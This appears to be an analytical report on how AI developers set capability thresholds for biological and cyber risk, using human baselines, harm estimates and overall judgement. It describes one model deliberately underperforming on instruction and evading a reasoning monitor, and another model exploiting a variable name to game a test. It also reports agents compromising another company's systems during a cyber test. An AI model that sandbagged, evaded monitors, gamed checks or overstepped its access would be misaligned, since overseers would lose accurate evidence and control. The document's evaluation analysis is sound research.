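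SecureBio made a fairer comparison by scoring each model against each virologist on questions matched to that virologist. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

The experts' average score, like a panel's unadjusted cut score, is too high a threshold for ruling out a capability, because roughly half the experts would fall below it. The competent people in the table above average about 64 points, and a cut there would fail nearly half of them. A contrasting-groups study would have shown this, but it requires a second group of people who are not competent.

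A virologist's low score also partly reflects disagreement within the field, because each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data strongly represents that consensus. It also found a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the key, and the models may not have been wrong in all of them.

### Beating every expert

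In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, outscoring every virologist who had taken it. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. GPT-5.5 also outscored every expert on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and human pathogens. On World Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge, it outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

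SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes similar results for the model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above every human expert on all four tests, with about 54% on the virology test and 68% on World Class Biology. SecureBio's biologists also questioned a version of the model without safeguards and found that it gave experts meaningful help. Despite its test scores, they found that human input was still necessary because of the model's limited judgement and perspective.

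The claim that a model beats every expert is weaker when the group of experts is small. Suppose experts' scores follow a normal curve with an average of 22% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 20 experts would typically score about 41%, and the best of 200 nearly 50%. A model that scores 45% would probably beat everyone in the smaller group but not everyone in the larger one. Luck also matters when each expert answers only a few questions. An expert with a 20% chance of answering each question correctly has a 1 in 25 chance of getting two out of two right, and no model could beat that score.

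### Unequal time, tools and effort

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, says developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any important differences between their test and the model's. These details can change how a comparison between human and model scores should be interpreted.

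Zhang and colleagues, for example, compared novices who had access to several language models with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks, so the extra time may explain some of their advantage. The comparison between the two novice groups is more trustworthy because the main difference between them was access to the models.

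Skills that the test isn't meant to measure can also distort a baseline. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a test of three computer-based tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot. The human participants were PhD biologists with at least two years of coding experience. Every model beat the median biologist on every task, but all three tasks involved programming in Python, where the biologists fell behind most consistently. The biologists' scores also varied considerably, which SecureBio thinks was probably partly because some were more motivated than others. A paid participant may try less hard than someone determined to build a weapon.

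Most of these faults lower the human score. Experts who are rushed, bored or unable to ask a colleague do worse than they could, so a cut score based on their performance is too low and produces false alarms. For a dangerous capability, a false alarm is safer than a miss, although the low human score makes "better than experts" a less impressive result.

Cybersecurity tests face the same problems and may need a baseline measured in time. A professional with enough time might eventually break into most practice systems, so how long she takes is more informative than whether she succeeds. Anthropic's software-engineering threshold already uses human time in this way, referring to tasks that take a person two to eight hours. But time depends heavily on tools and familiarity. A tester who has to learn an unfamiliar system first will take longer than its regular administrator, so a baseline set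 by her time will make the task look harder than it is.

### When all new models are above the line

Most leading models since 2024 have scored above the median virologist on the virology test. Scores have risen a great deal in that time, but a cut at the median virologist doesn't separate o3 from GPT-5.6 Sol, because both score above it. A developer therefore can't use that cut to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

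Raising the cut from the median expert's performance to the best expert's kept it above what models could do for about two more years, but they have now passed that too. The next cut might be the performance of a team of specialists who can consult each other, which is also closer to how laboratories work. That would help for a while, but Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, identifies a limit that recruiting better experts can't remove. Experts write the questions and check the answers, so once models outperform the best experts, nobody can supply reliable answers to questions hard enough to test the models.

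Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, suggests using tasks that people can't do but whose results they can check, such as predicting the outcome of a new experiment. He admits that this won't work for things like ideas and research directions, whose value may take years to become clear. Also, if no person can do a task, the human baseline will be close to zero or to chance, so it can't be used to decide how good is good enough. Such tests could still rank models, but the cut score would have to come from somewhere else.

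### Whether a model that beats experts can help a novice

Anthropic's weapons threshold was about helping people with basic technical backgrounds, which a comparison with experts doesn't measure directly. *Uplift* is how much more successful a person is with the model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory.

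They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The models included o3, which had beaten 94% of the virologists, and had their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

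The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people perform worse, but it is also weak evidence that they didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

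A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but it is much smaller than the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks with some of the same models. In the laboratory, the models could give people usable instructions for growing cells but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. Questions that experts write in technical language hide this problem because the expert has already worked out what to ask.

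SecureBio had anticipated part of this objection. It conceded that asking a detailed troubleshooting question takes some expertise, but argued that manuals and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point of getting stuck, where expert advice matters most. The trial doesn't refute this for patient or skilled users, and models have improved since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Still, the result counts against assuming that a model that outperforms most virologists on questions will give novices a similar advantage in the laboratory.

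### What a low score can still rule out

Defenders of human baselines can accept all of this and use the baselines only to rule capabilities out, as Anthropic tried to do with its deduplication task. Ho and Berg (2025) argue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a low score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". On this view, the Hong trial is not an objection because it concerns models with high scores.

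The argument is good, but it depends on why the score is low. SecureBio gave Claude Opus 4 its human pathogens test, and the model refused more than 90% of the questions. If testers counted refusals as wrong answers, the model would score below 10%. But it did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, so someone who got past the refusals would have a very capable assistant.

Using human performance to set the cut also depends on choosing the right people for the baseline. A novice may not need advice as good as the median virologist's, and a competent graduate student's might be enough. If so, the cut for ruling out the capability should come from the weakest group whose advice would make a significant difference to the novice, and a baseline of established experts would set it too high. The choice of baseline hardly matters for the leading models on existing biology tests, because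 they score above the experts. A developer who wants to rule out the capability in those models needs a harder test or different evidence.

The contrasting-groups method could identify the right people. Zieky and Perie say that when a test is meant to predict later performance, judges should classify people by how they perform later. Researchers could have advisers of varying expertise each help some novices in a laboratory, then sort the advisers by whether their novices did better than novices without help. All the advisers would then take the virology test. The resulting cut score would reflect the ability to help somebody, which is what the capability threshold describes. The study would be expensive because, at the completion rates Hong and colleagues saw, 100 novices would produce only about six successes to divide among all the advisers.

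## The view that estimated harm should set the cut

People who favour harm-based thresholds would set the cut at the score where expected harm passes a limit agreed in advance, because they think a score matters only because of the harm it makes likely. A developer could know the exact score at which a model starts to help novices and still not know how many people would misuse that help or how much damage they would do. Two models with the same score can also carry very different risks if anyone can download one while the other runs only inside the company that built it.

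This is a strong argument because the other methods leave harm out. A panel can estimate what a borderline model would score, and a human baseline can show that a model beats most virologists, but someone deciding on a release wants to know how much damage could follow. Google DeepMind already words its cyberattack threshold in terms of expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering models that give enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale". The wording doesn't specify how much harm is severe, so someone still has to work out a number.

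### From a score to an amount of harm

The basic calculation for one kind of attack over a year is:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, and it has three steps that must all work. They get into a company's network half the time. Once inside, they manage to build and run malware a quarter of the time, and after that they collect a ransom 80% of the time. An attempt therefore succeeds 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 10%, of the time. If each success costs the victim $2 million, expected harm is 1,000 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $200 million a year.

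If an AI model raises the chance of success at the malware step from 25% to 35%, the overall chance becomes 14% and expected harm becomes $280 million a year, an increase of $80 million. If the agreed limit on added harm is $100 million a year, a model reaches it when it raises that chance to 37.5%. The cut score is the benchmark score such a model would get.

The cut also depends on things that no benchmark measures. If the model made phishing emails so cheap that criminals attempted 1,500 attacks a year, expected harm would rise to $300 million, the whole allowance, even if the model was no help with malware.

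Koessler and colleagues would use an estimate like this only to help set a capability threshold. In the example, a company would first calculate the harm, conclude that the danger begins when a model raises the malware step to 37.5%, and describe that ability in its capability threshold. It could then test each new model without re-estimating the number of ransomware attacks.

This seems a sensible division of labour. Engineers can repeat a test and get roughly the same result, while two teams estimating next year's attacks may get very different results. The company also keeps a record of why it chose its threshold, so it knows to lower it if attacks become more frequent. However, every error in the harm estimate carries over to the capability threshold, which may look more reliable than the estimate behind it.

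### Five hacking tasks

The link between a benchmark score and the chance of real-world success is particularly hard to establish. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it by asking cybersecurity experts in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks.

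In their scenario, a criminal gang sends targeted phishing emails to a large US company, gets into its systems and installs malware, which it uses to steal data or money or to demand a ransom. The experts judged only the malware step. The researchers told them to assume the gang had already got in and had full use of an AI model with no safeguards in effect.

The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises in which the participant has to find a hidden piece of text. Each exercise has a *First Solve Time*, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks related to malware, with First Solve Times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. The tasks range from analysing a malicious script, the easiest, to getting commands past a web application's firewall, the hardest.

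For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of creating the malware if that task was "the hardest task that the LLM [large language model] can solve". The researchers gave them a baseline of 25% for a gang without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop. They had 15 minutes per task to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it and revise, following a structured procedure called the IDEA protocol.

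Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts who had misinterpreted what they were asked. The experts put the gang's chance at 30–35% with the models of that time and 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench.

That second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. The published answers include five complete sets, three from Group A and two from Group B, with these average final estimates:

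| First Solve Time of the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical tasks would help them a great deal. Group B saw the exercises as isolated puzzles, whereas real malware work involves many connected problems. They also thought few people know how to use a model effectively for such work.

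Both arguments are plausible, and more testing on Cybench wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both groups already assumed that the model could solve the tasks. The disagreement greatly affects the cut score. If a company decided that no model may raise the gang's chance above 40%, Group A's estimates would put the cut at the 42-minute task, while Group B's would give no reason for a cut anywhere on this benchmark. Averaging all five people's estimates gives 58% for the hardest task, which isn't close to any individual estimate.

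The rise in the estimates may also be partly due to the order of the tasks, since some participants said that seeing them in order of increasing difficulty had inclined them to go higher each time. They weren't raising their estimates automatically, though, because Group A's estimate fell slightly at the 123-minute task, which one member considered more tedious than creative. Tasks like this are a problem for First Solve Time, which can be long just because a task is laborious. Future workshops could reduce the ordering bias by giving experts the tasks in different orders.

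The question was also ambiguous. Experts wanted to know whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, how well the company was defended, and how much time the gang had. The workshop had few people and little time, and participants understood the question differently, so it is better evidence about the method's difficulties than about the gang's chances.

Models have since come close to solving every task in Cybench. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024. They give both 55% and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had listed a score of about 93% and excluded the benchmark as saturated.

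A score of 93% means solving about 37 of the 40 tasks, so the leading models can probably solve tasks as hard as the 330-minute one, although a total score doesn't show which tasks a model solved. If they can, the 40–65% estimate now applies to existing models. A cut on Cybench can no longer separate these models from more dangerous ones.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The workshop covered only one step of one attack. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published estimates of every term in the formula for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. They took the baseline without AI from crime data, case studies and expert review. To measure what models could do, they used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

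This takes a lot of expert time. The ransomware scenario for small and medium-sized companies has ten factors, and an expert who estimates each one at five levels of AI ability must make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used AI models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

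According to the estimates, the AI models of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and models that could solve every benchmark task would increase it further. The largest estimated increase from existing models was in amateur phishing. In some scenarios, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

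The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some of the rare, very large losses that raise an average. So part of the fall probably comes from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

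Human and simulated experts both estimated the small-company scenario, so their answers can be compared. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm was much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the humans were right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be far too low.

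The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. This is awkward for the harm-based view, because it adds two quantities to an ordinary capability test: the number of attempts and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the models, and they do not account for improvements in defences. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

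### A shared limit for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues wanted minimum thresholds that applied to every company and that outsiders could check. They give a good example of why. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no formal threshold, because Anthropic's policy didn't have one for cyberattacks.

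For a limit, they looked to laws in California and New York, which define catastrophic risks partly by damage of more than $1 billion. They then took a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divided it among ten kinds of attack. For each, they estimated how much harm a model like Mythos Preview would add if it were open to the public.

For example, they assume that without AI there are 50,000 ransomware attempts a year against large organisations, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume the model adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Over all ten kinds of attack, they estimate added harm of $67.9 billion a year.

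The $500 billion comes from outside research, though its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's results on the simulated network. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed most of the other figures, including how the total divides among the attacks, how many attempts AI adds and how often the simpler attacks succeed. They also set the benefits of AI for defenders at zero.

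Even the 60% success rate is doubtful. When the researchers multiplied separate estimates for each stage of the attack, they got 8.4%, which would reduce the ransomware line from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They say they have not resolved the difference.

A more basic problem is that the test score hardly affects the total. Most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes, whose contribution the researchers hold constant. Even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, the calculation gives $49.9 billion, about 50 times the $1 billion reference. So this calculation can't show where on the test the cut should go, which is what a harm-based method is supposed to do.

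Anterola and colleagues propose stricter safeguards for any model that can complete the simulated attack at all, regardless of the dollar figures, because no model before 2026 had done so. Testers would fix the computing budget and the number of attempts beforehand. The lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate would have to be above zero, so that one lucky run wouldn't be enough.

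That last condition doesn't do what they want, because the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose is above zero after a single success, so one lucky run would still be enough. An unlucky series could also hide the ability, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten of ten independent attempts. Still, the proposal is clear and easy to check. Somebody who rejected the whole harm calculation could accept it, because it really rests on a change in capability.

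The harm calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model. The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview would add about $136 billion of harm a year if anyone can download it, $68 billion if the public can use it only through the company's servers, and $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can use it. The adjustments behind these figures are guesses, but the ranking is plausible, and it can't be derived from a benchmark score alone. On these assumptions, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access to bring the harm below $1 billion a year. That gives an auditor a specific target to check, even if the right percentage turns out to be different.

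### Why there is no biological threshold

The same researchers tried to apply the method to biological weapons but did not arrive at a usable threshold. Crime reports and security tests give some evidence about cyberattacks, but sophisticated biological attacks in modern times are so rare that their rate is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often the whole process succeeds, and any casualty figure is hypothetical.

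Experts could still estimate the chance of success at each stage, from planning to evading detection. Anterola and colleagues found no published exercise that did this for every stage against an explicit baseline and was accepted by several companies. Nobody could check even good estimates against real attacks. The researchers therefore assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm per success.

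Existing tests also concentrate on the wrong stages. Many measure planning and laboratory knowledge, and models already score close to the maximum on some of the planning tests. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so it is limited by the stages where people usually fail. If planning works half the time and the practical stages together work 2% of the time, the overall chance is 1%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise it only to 2%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues fits this pattern, since very few novices completed the core tasks even with models that did well on virology questions.

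Anterola and colleagues warn against being too reassured by this, because laboratory automation and biological design tools may make the practical stages easier. Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try both has a 19% chance of completing the stage, so an estimate that considers only one route would be too low.

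They do describe a possible future threshold, which would apply if a model raised the overall chance of success by more than a set ratio, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of simulated results, and if the gain came from the practical stages. Nobody yet has the estimates needed to apply it. It would also no longer be a threshold of expected harm, because it would count doubling a one-in-a-million chance the same as doubling a one-in-ten chance, which adds far more harm.

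### Are the numbers too precise?

Critics can reasonably object that a figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement when it is mostly based on guesses. Someone who reads it in a summary may never learn that the number of extra attacks was an assumption. The errors also multiply, so if the estimates of attempts, chance of success and harm per success were each three times too high, their product would be 27 times too high.

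The usual reply is that other methods depend on similar guesses but hide them. When Anthropic used the experts' average of 22.1% as a pass mark on a virology test, the choice made sense only if models scoring below it would add little harm. That depends on assumptions about who would use such a model and what they could do with it, even if nobody wrote them down. Murray and colleagues argue in a December 2025 report that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together.

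The Cybench workshop supports this. Without numbers, both groups might have agreed that a very capable model would help criminals "significantly", and nobody would have noticed that Group A expected more than three times as large an increase as Group B. But writing down an assumption doesn't make it more accurate. A harm estimate can justify a decision that would stay the same even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten or twenty, but it can't yet justify choosing 50% over 40% as the cut on a particular test.

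Numerical estimates are also supposed to be easier to prove wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and crime figures don't change, people can see that something needs reviewing. A claim that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to refute.

This is true for a tenfold increase, but the proposed limits are much smaller. An extra $1 billion a year is 0.2% of the $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime, and the uncertainty in that estimate is hundreds of times larger. AI could push harm well past the limit without anyone seeing it in the totals. Even $67.9 billion would be hard to detect and harder to attribute to AI.

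Researchers have a better chance of checking the individual steps, such as how often criminals of a given skill can build working malware with and without a model. After their workshop, Murray and colleagues recommended trials that measure this difference directly, and wrote that building more hacking exercises wouldn't help. Such trials could replace the experts' guesses about the chance of success, but they would not show how many people will try.

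## The view that no single score should decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state their capability thresholds in words, collect test scores and expert opinions, and then judge whether a model has reached a threshold, rather than letting any of these methods decide alone. They may set cut scores for some of the tests, but decision-makers can overrule those scores in either direction.

The best argument against letting a single score decide is that a company can't have novices build a real biological weapon with a model's help to see whether it works. It has to test parts of the process instead, and any one test leaves out most of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* lists five abilities worth testing: coming up with ideas for a weapon, acquiring materials, designing and formulating the weapon, releasing it, and doing biological research autonomously.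 A test of laboratory troubleshooting covers part of the third. The Forum therefore recommends basing the decision on several kinds of evidence.

A threshold defined in words can also stay the same when the tests change. OpenAI has retired the two hacking tests it used for its "High" cybersecurity level because models had saturated them, but it could keep looking for the same capability with new tests. OpenAI's new model Astra already scores 100% on one of the replacements.

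A fixed threshold also gives a developer a target, which in this case is a low score. Training a model to refuse the test's questions could lower its score without removing its knowledge. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which would have put it below a threshold of 75%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform unprompted, but it does make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

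Weighing several tests together helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and each of three tests is three times as likely to give a high score if the model has the ability than if it doesn't. The odds start at 1 to 4. One high score makes them 3 to 4, or 43%, and three independent high scores make them 27 to 4, or 87%. But if all three tests are written questions that miss the same practical skills, the second and third high scores raise the probability only slightly above 43%.

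### What the frameworks ask for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological weapon without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

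OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" chosen beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper investigation such as a laboratory trial. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group then sends recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

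As of May 2025, Google DeepMind's biological threshold covered a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Anthropic's was similar at the time. The Frontier Model Forum, which collected these definitions, points out that every company uses a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each developer has to judge what the word means.

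The companies also measure assistance against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon uses whatever else is publicly available. Suppose 1% of novices would succeed at some task with the tools of 2021, 4% with today's free tools and 5% with a new model. Novices would be five times as likely to succeed with the new model as with the 2021 tools, but only 1.25 times as likely as with today's free tools. Two companies could agree on all of these facts and still reasonably disagree about whether the model's assistance is significant.

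Anthropic moved further towards overall judgement in February 2026, when it adopted a new version of its policy. According to *Section 2*, an independent summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on assessments of overall risk. Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models together.

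### Counting cut scores in biology

OpenAI's biological assessment of Astra in September 2026 shows how much work cut scores can still do inside an overall judgement. OpenAI used four tests for the High level:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
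| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds are human baselines. Three are roughly the 80th-percentile expert score, and the 80% threshold for tacit knowledge is the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question were used. On the virology test, OpenAI's 31% threshold is higher than the 22.1% that Anthropic used in 2025, which was the experts' average.

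OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because the model might know what it refuses to say. Counted this way, Astra was above three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On the raw scores, it was above only two. If exceeding one threshold were enough, Astra would be High under both counts, and if all four were required, it would be High under neither. Under a majority rule, it would be High only if refusals counted as correct. The framework has no rule for how many thresholds a model must exceed, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether two would have been enough.

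For the Critical level, OpenAI used four other tests, which ask a model to predict the results of biological experiments. It set three of the thresholds partly from a survey of 14 outside experts and admitted that setting them was difficult. Astra met none of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. This is close to deciding by cut scores, although the company calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

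A test that OpenAI has retired shows why somebody should look beyond the score. The model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts and could not have learned it from the scores alone.

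### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's documents on Astra's cyber abilities give no cut score for the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, with no person involved, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

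On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this level out, based on a few days of testing and on expert assessments. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met it.

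Astra's most impressive score, a perfect result on ExploitBench, counted for less than one might expect because OpenAI suspected that the model had seen old flaws in training. In this benchmark, a model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to turn it into a working attack. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one from 2024 that it recalled. OpenAI then tested it on a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

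The evidence that most closely matched the threshold's wording came from unscored experiments. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's security within 12 hours.

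This is strong evidence, but it doesn't quite match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many" systems, while OpenAI describes two. A person also had to notice the missing protections and send Astra back to work, which is arguably human intervention. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

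OpenAI reports Irregular's results without explaining how it weighed them against its own. It could reasonably have given them less weight, because one success shows that a model can do something, while a failure may only show that the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability. Missing a Critical model would also be a worse error than wrongly classifying a model as Critical. The verdict therefore seems defensible, though OpenAI leaves out most of the argument for it.

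Later events are harder to check against the framework. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to address new legal requirements, but kept the earlier one as the foundation. The Astra announcements use the 2025 wording of the threshold and mention no new version.

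Besides pausing less secure work with Astra in August, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber test. It paused larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it classified Astra as Critical. Whether these pauses amount to the promised halt depends on when the safeguards became adequate, which was also a matter of judgement.

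### Verdicts by comparison

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. The CB-2 verdict relies partly on the comparison with an earlier model's weaknesses.

Anthropic has reached other verdicts in a similar way. In June, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. In July, it supported its assessment of Claude Opus 5 by noting that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Benchmarks still contribute to these assessments. For example, Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence on CB-1 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

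These comparisons don't need a cut score, but any mistake in the verdict on the earlier model carries over to the verdict on the new one. They also require tests hard enough to distinguish the models, since two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on harder work.

Another weak point in the argument about Opus 5.5 is that the user might already have an ability the model lacks. If making a novel weapon requires several abilities, a model that lacks one can't do the whole job alone, but that doesn't necessarily stop the model and user together. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's higher threshold, the users were state programmes with their own expert teams. A weakness in the model's scientific judgement would hold back a novice much more than it would those teams. The verdict is convincing only if the likely users also lack the missing abilities.

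In another case, Anthropic did not follow a test's threshold. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, describes how the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on a test with a 100-fold threshold. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. It then based its verdict on the model's autonomy mainly on qualitative impressions and an internal survey of 16 people. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing protections but thought that its process was "breaking down".

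Anthropic was probably right to set aside the score, since a large speedup on one task doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job. It had reasoned similarly in 2025, when its models passed the deduplication test. But this made the new verdict only as reliable as the survey of Anthropic's staff, who know the model better than almost anyone but also work for the company that wants to release it.

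### Thresholds on the speed of research

Developers also set thresholds based on the speed of AI research. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a "generational" improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's version is a sustained doubling of the research progress attributable to AI.

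Such a threshold doesn't depend on a single test. When a benchmark saturates, researchers can switch to a harder one, provided they can link the two scales. The threshold also addresses a problem with Glass's proposal to judge change instead of absolute level: many small steps can add up without any of them looking alarming. If the baseline stays fixed at 2024, those steps accumulate until they reach the threshold.

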